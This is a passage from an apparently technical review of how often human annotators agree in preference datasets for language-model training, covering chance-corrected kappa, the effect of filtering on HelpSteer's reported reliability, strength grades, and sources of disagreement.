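The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels, although a model that learned to predict the majority's choice could exceed it. Overall, the experts did not agree more often than OpenAI's contractors did in 2020 and 2022. The reports are harder to judge than short summaries, which may have cancelled out the experts' advantage. Annotators probably also agree less because each person's own choices are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who saw the same pairs again after three days preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time.

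### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Some of the lowest agreement percentages come from studies that gave annotators more answer options. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, built a large preference dataset with GPT-4 as the annotator and then checked it against human judgments. Three students compared 400 pairs of responses, drawn equally from the dataset and three other sets of prompts, and could call a tie. Any two students gave the same answer 54.7% to 58.1% of the time.

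*SocialArena* (2026), which tests the social intelligence of language models, gave its three annotators four labels to choose from. All three agreed on 39.2% of the samples, exactly two agreed on 52.5%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.3%. Two randomly chosen annotators would therefore agree about 57% of the time.

The study compares its results with the 25% agreement two people would reach by guessing randomly among four equally common labels. The real chance level is higher if annotators seldom chose some of the labels, as it is when they rarely use ties.

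The table lists the main rates in order of year. For MT-Bench, it gives the first-turn figures.

| Project | Year | Who was compared | Options and ties | Chance agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Two annotators | Best of four | 25% | 38% (continuations), 46% (summaries) |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Two authors | Best of four | 25% | 62% (continuations), 61% (summaries) |
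| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Two annotators | Two summaries, indifference excluded | 50% | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | Two researchers | Two summaries, indifference excluded | 50% | 73% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Two annotators who supplied training data | Rankings split into pairs, ties not stated | About 50% | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Two annotators who did not | Ties not stated | About 50% | 77.3% |
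| Bai and colleagues | 2022 | A researcher and a crowdworker | Two replies, weakest preferences removed | 50% | About 63% |
| MT-Bench | 2023 | Two people | Ties counted, then excluded | 33%, then 50% | 63%, then 81% |
| Dai and colleagues | 2023 | Crowdworkers | Ties not stated | About 50% | 69.0% (helpfulness), 66.5% (safety), 61.7% (overall) |
| Cui and colleagues | 2024 | Two students | Ties counted | 33% | 55% to 58% |
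| Zhou and colleagues | 2024 | Students | No ties | 50% | 70% (helpfulness), 86% (harmlessness) |
| Lyu and colleagues | 2024 | One annotator and the most common answer of three others | Ties counted | About 48% | 67.0% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2026 | Two experts | Ties not stated | About 50% | 71.4% |
| *SocialArena* | 2026 | Two annotators | Four labels | 25% if all are equally common | About 57% |

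Ranking these projects by the last column would be misleading because its figures are not corrected for chance. The two OpenAI authors agreed on 62% of the book continuations in 2019, while the experts agreed on 71.4% of the research reports in 2026. After correction for chance, the OpenAI authors agreed slightly more, at 0.49 compared with 0.43 for the experts.

Comparing an annotator with a group also raises the agreement rate, because a group's most common answer is more predictable than one person's. Ignoring ties, Lyu and colleagues' 67.0% corresponds to between 62% and 67% for two individuals. The lower figure applies if all pairs are equally hard, and the higher one if every pair is either obvious or answered at random. After correcting for chance, this range is 0.25 to 0.34. The students in Cui and colleagues' check reach about 0.34 if they used all three answers equally often, and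 somewhat less if ties were rarer. The gap of about 11 points between the two studies may therefore not reflect a real difference in agreement.

Excluding pairs on which annotators disagree also raises measured agreement. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4's labels matched people's choices on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. In another sample, they kept only pairs on which all three annotators had agreed, and the rates were 84.7% and 97.6%. The samples differ, but removing contested pairs would raise agreement even with the same judges. A dataset that contains only the comparisons on which people agreed will therefore look more reliable than one that contains them all.

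### What happens as responses become more alike

Annotators may agree less often now that language models have improved greatly since 2019, because pairs of good responses might be harder to judge than pairs in which one is clearly bad. OpenAI's researchers agreed least often when both summaries came from the same trained model, and in the MT-Bench study people and GPT-4 agreed more often when one model was much better than the other.

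Anthropic's reward models offer indirect support. Bai and colleagues tested them on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as the threshold rose. They give three possible reasons: good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring replies are usually close in score. The first and third would affect people too, but the second comes from the model's training, so the decline doesn't show how much human agreement falls.

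Two annotators agreed 72% of the time on short summaries in 2020, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on research reports in 2026, so the published rates don't show a decline. But the people, tasks and models all changed, and better annotators or clearer instructions could have hidden a drop caused by more similar responses. A fair test would have the same people judge pairs of responses from older and newer models, on the same prompts and in random order.

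The way a project pairs responses also affects how similar they are. Lyu and colleagues compared 32 models of widely varying size with one strong model, so in some pairs one response is much better than the other. Zhou and colleagues excluded pairs whose GPT-4 scores were 2.5 points or more apart on a five-point scale, to keep their benchmark difficult.

Developers who train a model in rounds have less control over which responses annotators judge, because the responses must come from the latest version. Anthropic, for example, gave its crowdworkers updated models roughly every week. If a developer measures agreement only in the first round, when many responses have obvious faults, the rate may overstate agreement in later rounds.

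## How well do annotators agree on how much better it is?

Annotators agree only moderately on direction and strength combined. On unfiltered grades, published weighted kappas range from about 0.27 to 0.49. The values for NVIDIA's preference datasets are much higher, between 0.84 and 0.89, but they cover only the grades left after a filter removed the largest disagreements.

### How filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878

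Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference with weighted kappa. It was 0.489 on the raw grades, which they call moderate. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three closest grades for each pair and dropped pairs where those three were more than two points apart. It rose again, to 0.878, when they also dropped pairs whose average grade was 0. They take the first increase as a sign that removing outliers improves agreement, and the final value as a sign that the data are reliable.

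Some sample sets of grades show what the filter does. The first two are from the paper, and the others are invented. A negative grade means the annotator preferred response 1.

| Grades from individual annotators | Three closest | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| -3, -1, 2, 3 | -1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the grades are four points apart |
| -1, -1, 1 | -1, -1, 1 | Survives the first filter, then dropped because the average rounds to 0 |
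| -3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | Kept as a 2 |
| -3, -3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | Kept as a 3 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 | Kept as a 2 |

In the third set, the average squared difference between two annotators falls from 11.3 to 0.7 when the -3 is removed. The annotator who gave that rating may have misread a response, or may have been the only one to notice a serious error. In the fourth set, two of the five annotators rated response 1 much better, but the pair appears in the dataset as a unanimous "much better" for response 2.

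The filter affects direction more than its description suggests. Its two steps together remove every pair on which the three closest annotators did not all prefer the same response, about 30% of the pairs. Two annotators who prefer the same response can't be more than two points apart, because their grades lie between 1 and 3 or between -3 and -1, so a larger gap means that they prefer different responses. The only opposite grades within two points of each other are -1 and 1, and any mixture of three of those averages to 0 after rounding.

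With five annotators, a pair can't even fail the first step, since at least three of them must prefer the same response.

### What is left for kappa to measure

Among the grades that survive both steps, agreement on direction is 100% by construction. Kappa can then fall below 1 only because annotators differ on strength, and it doesn't fall far. Let $A$ be the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same response, and $s$ the strength grade from 1 to 3. If choices are balanced between the two responses and one annotator's strength grade gives no clue to the other's, weighted kappa with numerical distances is

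$$\kappa_w = \frac{\bar{s}^{\,2}}{\overline{s^2}}\,(2A - 1)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average strength and $\overline{s^2}$ the average of its square. If the three grades are equally common, the fraction is 0.857. With $A$ equal to 1, kappa is also 0.857, even though the annotators agree on strength no more than chance would predict. If the software measures distance by position on the scale, the value is 0.771.

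Even annotators who picked one of the six grades at random would reach these values. With three such annotators per pair, a quarter of the pairs would pass the filter, and on those pairs all three would prefer the same response.

NVIDIA's 0.878 is therefore weak evidence of agreement on strength. Under the same assumption that all grades are equally common, it corresponds to a weighted kappa for strength alone of about 0.15 if disagreements are weighted by the numerical distance between grades, and 0.47 if they are weighted by the distance between the grades' positions on the scale. The higher estimate may be closer, because the scikit-learn function that Wang and colleagues cite uses positions by default. Even that estimate overstates agreement among annotators, because the procedure keeps those whose grades were most alike.

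The raw value of 0.489 is more informative. If the strength grades had been random, annotators would have needed to agree on direction about 79% of the time to produce this value, or about 82% if distances are measured by position. Annotators in most other projects agree less often than that, so NVIDIA's annotators probably shared some sense of how large a difference was.

### Why HelpSteer3's 0.890 is hard to interpret

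In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same procedure to more than 40,000 pairs and report a weighted kappa of 0.890. They attribute this agreement to strict recruitment, quality control, and the removal of outliers and of pairs with large disagreements. Without a kappa for the raw grades as well, readers can't tell how much the removal raised it.

For the older dataset, the value to compare with the new 0.890 is 0.843, because both include pairs whose average is 0. Their table instead lists 0.878, which excludes those pairs.

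Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how widely the grades are spread. When annotators use the ends of the scale more, the disagreement expected by chance grows, so the same absolute differences between annotators produce a higher kappa.

The effect shows up within HelpSteer3-Preference. Kappa is 0.896 for general prompts and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English, and the standard deviations of the averaged grades are 2.04 and 1.70, respectively. If these roughly match the spread of individual grades, the average squared difference between two annotators is about 0.9 in both subsets. The multilingual annotators seem to have disagreed by about as much as the others, but their grades covered a narrower range.

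### Agreement before any filtering

Dataset builders usually published only the combined label, so individual annotators' grades used to be hard to obtain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, released the individual annotations for two datasets with the help of the datasets' creators. In one of them, MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268.

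In the other dataset, HelpSteer2, annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between an annotator's two ratings, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. This gave a kappa of 0.389.

NVIDIA's explicit comparisons have a raw kappa of 0.489. They cover largely the same responses as the ratings, and annotators made them right after rating. Asking directly how much better a response is may therefore produce somewhat more agreement than subtracting one rating from another, since a difference contains the errors of both ratings. However, the two values use different categories and don't cover exactly the same pairs.

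Zhang and colleagues also published a figure showing how often each combination of two annotators' answers occurred. Readers could use these frequencies to calculate agreement on direction and on strength separately, but the agreement statistics in the text are a combined kappa and the share of diverging preferences, where annotators chose opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. That share was 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

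On some diverging pairs, annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses. In the test sets, this happened on 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs. The paper gives the shares for the full datasets as 0.11% and 15%, but 0.11% is evidently a misprint for 11%.

The combined kappa does limit how well MultiPref's annotators can have agreed on direction. On a scale with two strength grades, the fraction in the formula above is at least 0.889. So even if the strength grades were random, a combined kappa of 0.268 would imply a kappa of only about 0.30 for direction, with ties counted as a midpoint. The annotators must often have disagreed about which response was better, or whether either was, because disagreement about strength alone can't explain such a low combined kappa.

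### Llama 2's reliability figures

Meta's paper on Llama 2 reports how well annotators agreed when evaluating finished models. This is the closest available evidence on the reliability of the grades that Meta turned into margins. Three annotators compared each pair of responses on a seven-point scale, across about 4,000 prompts. Touvron and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected statistic that penalises large disagreements more. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the pair of models.

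Agreement was towards the low end when the models were similar in quality. The largest Llama 2 chat model, for example, won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied in 31.5%. Agreement was towards the high end when one model was clearly better, as with Llama 2's 34-billion-parameter chat model, which won more than 75% of its comparisons with Falcon. Annotators evidently find it easier to give similar grades when the gap in quality is large, though a combined statistic can't show whether they agree more on strength or only on direction.

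For safety, annotators rated single responses from 1 to 5, and Gwet's statistic ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, with an average of 0.92 on responses from Llama 2's chat models. The 0.92 can't be compared with NVIDIA's or MultiPref's kappas, because Gwet's statistic can be high simply because one answer dominates. If two people each call 95% of responses safe at random, Cohen's kappa is 0, but AC1, the unweighted version of Gwet's statistic, is about 0.90. Most of the responses were safe, and reliability was lower for models that broke the safety rules more often.

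Gwet's statistic should inflate agreement on the helpfulness grades much less, because those grades are spread over more of the scale. The range of 0.37 to 0.55 fits well with the other raw values. However, it comes from people grading finished models, and Meta's training data used a different scale with no option solely for ties.

### Vendors and individuals use the scale differently

The grades in HelpSteer3-Preference suggest that whole groups of annotators use the strength grades differently. NVIDIA hired Scale AI to annotate the general, science and code subsets, and another company, Translated, to annotate the multilingual subset. In Scale AI's three subsets, the averaged grades peak near "better" on both sides of 0. In Translated's subset they peak near 0, because annotators often preferred one response only slightly or disagreed about which was better.

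Wang and colleagues offer two explanations in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the models' responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when models were weaker and people may have asked them simpler things.

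| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Where the averaged grades peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better" on both sides |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better" on both sides |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near "better" on both sides |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

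Neither explanation accounts for every row. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their grades are strong. Scale AI also annotated the older dataset, where the grades are mild. The vendor may have changed how it trained annotators between the two projects, or responses to code prompts may really differ more, for example because one program runs and the other doesn't. To settle the question, NVIDIA would have had to give both vendors' annotators some of the same pairs.

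The uncertainty matters when combining the subsets. If the vendors' habits explain the pattern, a 2 from one group means about the same as a 1 from the other, so a loss that uses the grades as margins will set different margins for equal differences in quality.

Individuals differ too, which may be why OpenAI's summarisation team set a separate confidence threshold for each annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues address the same problem in their training method by ranking comparisons by strength only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, because a signal of strength may be valid only within a group. Their main example of a signal is response time, but the same reasoning applies to grades. An annotator's 3 probably marks a bigger difference than the same annotator's 1, but not necessarily a bigger one than a colleague's 2.

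Developers could largely correct for such habits by rescaling each person's grades, but rescaling would not help when annotators rank the sizes of the differences in a different order or when their grades change from day to day. The published kappas combine all three kinds of disagreement.

### When ratings contradict choices

Another test of how well people judge the size of a difference is to ask for it in two formats. If an annotator rates one response 6 and the other 4, they should also prefer the first when comparing the two directly.

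In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate responses from one small model, Alpaca-7B, on a scale of 1 to 7 and, independently, compare the same responses in pairs. Across 500 comparisons, the two formats gave the same result (a win for either response or a tie) only 40.6% of the time. Agreement by chance would have been about 33%, given how often each format produced each result.

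The paper describes ratings and comparisons as inconsistent in about 60% of the data, but most of the mismatches are mild. In 45% of comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a preference. Many of these mismatches are expected with whole-number ratings, since a person can give two responses a 5 and still like one a little more. In another 14.2%, the ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other. When both formats produced a preference, they favoured the same response 66% of the time.

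The responses in the inconsistent cases were also closer in perceived quality. Annotators' explanations suggest that the format sometimes changes what they pay attention to. In one case, annotators who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The format used for evaluation can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses directly with those of a reference model, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. This advantage disappeared when people rated the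 responses separately, with gains of 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings.

The study collected the two kinds of judgement independently, so some of the contradictions may come from annotators disagreeing with each other. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed this possibility by having the same people do both tasks. They recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and took 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each annotator rated responses from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs at a different time and in a different order.

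A person's ratings and choices agreed 60% of the time, counting ties. They contradicted each other outright in 12% of cases, only slightly fewer than in the earlier study. The difference between a person's two ratings correlated at 0.55 with the direction and strength of the preference they recorded in the comparison.

The link is much closer in NVIDIA's data, where Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the averaged preference and the difference in averaged helpfulness ratings. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its rating was three or four points higher 93.4% of the time. But these are averages of grades selected for their similarity, which cancels out much of the individual error, so individual grades could be far less consistent. The annotators also gave their preferences immediately after their ratings, so they may have remembered the ratings and kept their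 answers consistent.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same pairs caused large disagreements in both formats. The overlap was only about a quarter, and they conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the pair. But each pair had only two annotators, so a large disagreement may depend partly on who judged it. In that case, the overlap would be fairly low even if some pairs were difficult in both formats.

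### How much noisier are grades than choices?

The comparison task in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study comes closest to answering this question directly. Annotators chose a response or neither, then recorded whether the difference was small or large. The weighted kappa was 0.40 for direction alone, with "neither" as the midpoint, and 0.43 for direction and strength together, so at first sight adding strength does not reduce agreement.

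But the combined kappa mostly reflects agreement on direction. Annotators called 44% of the differences small and 36% large, and chose neither response in the remaining 20%. If they had assigned the strengths at random, the formula above would give a combined kappa of about 0.36. The observed kappa was 0.43, so annotators agreed on strength somewhat more than chance would predict, but the difference is too small to show that they judge strength as reliably as direction.

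Two annotators preferred opposite responses on 19% of the pairs. On 13% of all pairs, their grades were three or four points apart on a scale from -2 to 2, which is possible only if they preferred opposite responses and at least one of them graded their choice "much better". About two thirds of the opposite preferences therefore included a "much better" grade. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with these large differences, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. As with NVIDIA's data, kappa rose because the disagreements were removed, so the increase is weak evidence of how reliable the remaining annotators are.

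The available values for whole signed scales are:

| Data | How annotators recorded strength | Filtered? | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Slightly or significantly better, ties allowed | No | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between separate ratings | No | Weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | A little or much better, ties allowed | No | Weighted kappa | 0.43 |
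| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three grades on each side, no tie | No | Weighted kappa | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same | Yes, averages of 0 kept | Weighted kappa | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same | Yes, averages of 0 removed | Weighted kappa | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | The same | Yes, averages of 0 kept | Weighted kappa | 0.890 |
| Llama 2 evaluations | Seven points | No | Gwet's AC2 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

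None of these values measures agreement on strength alone. The missing comparison is between how often annotators choose the same response and how well their strength grades agree when they do, with both figures corrected for chance and taken from the same unfiltered data. The 2026 studies measure other things. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tests whether one person's grade predicts another person's choice of response. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* covers only direction, so it is unknown how often someone who said "much better" would say so again.

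Researchers could make the first comparison with existing annotations. For example, Zhang and colleagues released the individual annotations for MultiPref, which include four people's choices and strength grades for every pair.

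## Does a stronger grade mean that other people would agree?

A second annotator is probably more likely to choose the same response when the first annotator gave a strong grade, but the difference is smaller than some published figures suggest. The most striking figure, 100% agreement in a 2026 audit of HelpSteer3-Preference, follows from how NVIDIA filtered the data.

A grade is repeatable if another annotator, or the same one later, would give it again. It indicates a reliable direction if other people would choose the same response, whatever grade they gave. Grades can indicate a reliable direction fairly well even when they are poorly repeatable.

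In an invented set of 100 pairs, all annotators choose the same response on 40 clear pairs and choose at random on the other 60. Each annotator says "much better" on half of the clear pairs and a sixth of the others, and "slightly better" on the rest. When one annotator says "much better", a second chooses the same response 83% of the time, compared with 64% when the first says "slightly better". But when two annotators choose the same response, they agree on its strength only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.12.

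An annotator can also give very repeatable grades that are little help in predicting what anyone else would choose. For example, an annotator who hates bullet points might mark every response that uses them as much worse.

### Llama 2's accuracy by grade

Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and tested both on comparisons held out from each batch of annotations. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the response the annotator had chosen.

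| Reward model | Test comparisons | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |

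Accuracy falls with each lower grade and is little better than chance at the lowest. The overall averages are low because strong grades were uncommon. Given those averages, at most about a quarter of the safety comparisons and a third of the helpfulness comparisons could have received the top grade.

The Llama 2 paper reports that human agreement is also higher when the responses are more distinct, but gives no figures. The models' accuracies don't measure human agreement, because they depend on the model as well as the annotators. On the "significantly better" helpfulness comparisons, one model reached 80.7% and the other 64.6%, although both were tested against the same human judgements.

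High accuracy is still more informative than low accuracy. A model can't predict random choices, so 94.3% accuracy means that strong safety verdicts were far from random. If an annotator's grade had nothing to do with which response they chose, the earlier formula linking accuracy and agreement would put agreement on these pairs at 89% or more. Under the same assumption, agreement at the lowest grade could be anywhere from 51% to 100%, because people might agree about subtle differences that the model missed.

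Even the 89% is uncertain, because the grade an annotator gives may well be related to which reply they choose. Suppose nine out of ten people strongly prefer a refusal, and the tenth slightly prefers the other reply. Every "significantly better" verdict then favours the refusal, so a model could predict all of them, but a second annotator would still choose the other reply one time in ten.

Meta's procedure may also have widened the gap between grades. The margins in the training loss pushed the models to separate the two responses more when the grade was strong. Meta also left out safety comparisons in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, which excluded some verdicts that a safety model would have got wrong. In 18% of the remaining safety comparisons, the chosen response was safe and the other wasn't, and these are probably the easiest comparisons for such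 a model.

### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tests whether a strong grade predicts the same person's later choice. Participants compared two answers to one of their own ChatGPT queries, one written with access to facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants rejudged 75 of the same pairs three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. The table's 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's counts.

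| First grade | Same response preferred again | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The gap of 15 percentage points between the grades is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to establish it. The data are compatible with anything from a gap of about 36 points to one of 6 points in the opposite direction. If four of the 29 answers for "slightly better" pairs had been different, the gap would have almost closed. The uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate, because they treat the 75 judgements as independent when they came from only ten people, and one unusually inconsistent participant could have shifted the result.

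The scale may have produced part of the gap. The option "about the same" is one step from "slightly better" but two steps from "much better". The paper doesn't say whether a tie in the second session counted as a change, but it presumably did. Some of the 12 inconsistent "slightly better" judgements may therefore have been small shifts to a tie.

The 68.0% rate may be too high for ordinary comparisons. The researchers picked the 15 pairs with the largest relevant differences from about 100 candidates per participant. Strong grades also made up 61% of the repeated judgements but only 43% of the preferences in the main dataset. With the main dataset's share of strong grades, the overall rate would be about 65%.

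All participants judged answers to their own queries, so the retest measures only self-agreement. The researchers nevertheless relied on it when they restricted their reward model to "much better" judgements, which left 291 of 673 preferences. The retest included only 29 repeated judgements, which is weak support for discarding more than half of the data.

### Why the HelpSteer3 audit found 100% agreement

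*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (September 2026) directly tests whether a stronger grade means that other people would agree. For each pair of responses in HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers set aside one annotator's judgement. If all the remaining annotators preferred the same response, the researchers checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too. They then grouped the results by the average strength of the remaining annotators' grades.

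The last column of the table shows the calculated results of the same audit if three annotators per pair had each picked one of the six grades at random and NVIDIA had then applied its filter.

| Average strength of the others | Held-out judgements | Observed agreement | Agreement with random grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
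| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

The difference of 3.65 points between the weakest and strongest groups is statistically significant (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32), and a larger part of the dataset gave a similar difference of 4.2 points. But random grades would produce a difference of 10 points, so the result is not evidence that strong grades predict agreement.

The filter guarantees the 100% agreement in the two stronger groups. Wang and colleagues' procedure keeps opposite grades only if they are -1 and 1, so a held-out annotator can disagree on direction only when both of the others said "slightly better".

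This explanation requires that the audit used the filtered grades, and the evidence that it did is strong. NVIDIA's description of the public dataset lists individual preferences from up to three annotators per pair, although the company had asked for three to five. The audit's counts also fit exactly three grades per pair. A judgement is usable only if the other two annotators agree, so a unanimous pair yields three usable judgements and a pair split two to one yields only the dissenter's. The audit got 7,165 judgements from 2,467 pairs, which implies 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. The 118 dissenters make up 3.65% of the 3,236 judgements in the weakest group, which is exactly the share that disagreed.

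Even the 96.35% is partly predetermined. The average strength in that group is 1.229, which implies that the other two annotators gave a 1 and a 2 in about 46% of cases, where the held-out annotator could not disagree. In the remaining cases, both had given a 1, and the held-out annotator agreed about 93% of the time. Only this 93% could have come out differently, and the filter had already removed any disagreement stronger than -1.

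The paper warns that its 100% rates don't imply universal agreement, because the researchers counted only cases in which the other annotators already agreed. That warning is right, but the filtering is a more basic problem. To address it, the researchers would need to repeat the audit on the unfiltered grades.

### What unfiltered judgements suggest

Dsouza and Kovatchev's comparison task offers a rough check without a filter. Its two annotators preferred opposite responses on 19% of pairs, and on about two thirds of those pairs, at least one annotator rated their preferred response "much better".

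Combined with the shares of each grade reported earlier, these figures limit how well the grade can have predicted agreement. In the best case for the strong grade, the two annotators never both said "much better" for opposite responses. The other annotator would then have preferred the opposite response after 18% of "much better" judgements and 28% of "slightly better" ones. If the two annotators' strengths were unrelated on the pairs where they preferred opposite responses, the rates would be about 23% and 24%, and the grade would have barely predicted whether the other annotator disagreed.

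A strong grade can't guarantee that others would agree, since Zhang and colleagues found pairs with strong grades on both sides.

There are still reasons to expect some connection between stronger grades and agreement. Under the NVIDIA guidelines that Wang and colleagues reproduce, annotators use "slightly better" for matters of taste, on which people naturally differ, and "much better" for faults that they can often check. The connection should therefore be stronger in projects with rules like these than in projects where annotators grade by how strongly they feel.

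Hesitation is another possible sign that others would disagree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had three crowdworkers judge each pair, uncovering the text with the mouse as they read. The crowdworkers agreed less when they read for longer or moved more often between the prompt and the responses, which fits the idea that people agree less often on difficult decisions than on easy ones.

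However, de Langis and colleagues also found higher agreement when annotators reread part of the text, even though rereading adds a move. Annotators may sometimes reread out of care more than doubt. The study did not collect strength grades, so it is unknown whether the slower readers would have called their preferences slight.

OpenAI's summarisation project provides better evidence, but about confidence rather than the size of the difference. Annotators matched the researchers' choices about 73% of the time in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues also calculated confidence thresholds for 80% agreement. For a typical annotator, such a threshold can exist only if agreement rises with confidence. They do not report the agreement rates above and below these thresholds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

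### Why weak preferences can still be worth keeping

Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence judgements were less useful but still worth including, and their attempts to filter the data generally reduced the reward model's accuracy. These results give developers a reason to keep weak preferences, which the memory study discarded.

A simple calculation shows why both halves of that finding are plausible. Suppose most people prefer response A, and an annotator's choice matches the majority with probability $p$. If nothing else is known about the pair, the information in that choice, in bits, is

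$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A choice that matches the majority 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information, and one that matches 60% of the time carries 0.03. A developer would therefore need about 18 of the weaker judgements to equal one of the stronger ones. But once annotators have made the weaker judgements, keeping them adds almost no expense, and a reward model can combine many of them across similar pairs.

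The calculation assumes that the errors in weak judgements have no pattern. NVIDIA's tie-breaking rule about length could create a pattern, so a model trained on its "slightly better" grades may learn to prefer short answers even when users would want more detail.

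## Is disagreement a mistake, a wavering judgement or a difference in values?

Mistakes, wavering judgements and differences in values all contribute to disagreement, but published studies don't establish how much each contributes. Differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, seem to be more common than differences in moral or political values. People change their answers often enough that some apparent differences in taste are probably wavering judgements.

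*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes or unclear tasks, and signal, which comes from annotators' own beliefs and experiences. Researchers can usually remove noise by correcting the mistakes or improving the instructions. The division is useful, but a wavering judgement fits neither category well, because a person can have a real but weak preference that shows up in only some of their answers.

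### What each explanation predicts

A careless annotator skips a paragraph or presses the wrong button. An annotator with an unstable judgement reads both responses carefully but weighs their merits differently on different days. An unclear prompt can also divide careful readers. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of a question about Malaysia's independence. The right answer is 1957 if the question refers to the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it refers to the formation of Malaysia. Annotators can also differ in taste, for example over length and tone, or in moral and political values, for example over whether an assistant should help with a risky request.

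| Cause of disagreement | Same person sees the pair again | People discuss the pair | Instructions become clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Often corrects it | They agree once someone points it out | Little change |
| Unstable judgement | Often changes the answer | They may agree, but not for long | Helps if the instructions settle what matters most |
| Different readings of the prompt | Usually repeats the answer | They see that both readings make sense | They agree if the instructions pick a reading |
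| Different tastes | Repeats the answer | They still disagree | They can follow a rule, but their tastes remain |
| Different moral or political values | Repeats the answer | They still disagree | They can follow a rule, but some may object to it |

Repeated labels are the most informative of the three tests. Suppose two people choose opposite responses on 28% of pairs, and one person who sees a pair twice reverses the choice 10% of the time. Wavering and carelessness then account for 10 of the 28 percentage points, and lasting differences between people for the other 18. In general, if $p$ is one person's chance of choosing response A on a given pair,

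$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = 2\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

where $D_{\text{between}}$ is how often two people disagree, $D_{\text{within}}$ is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, and the right-hand side is twice the variance of $p$ across people, averaged over pairs. If everyone has the same $p$ on every pair, people disagree with each other exactly as often as with themselves. Annotators who remember their first answer will make $D_{\text{within}}$ too small and the lasting differences too large.

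Few preference studies show the same annotator a pair twice. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured only whether people agreed with themselves, so it has no comparable figure for agreement between two people on the same pairs.

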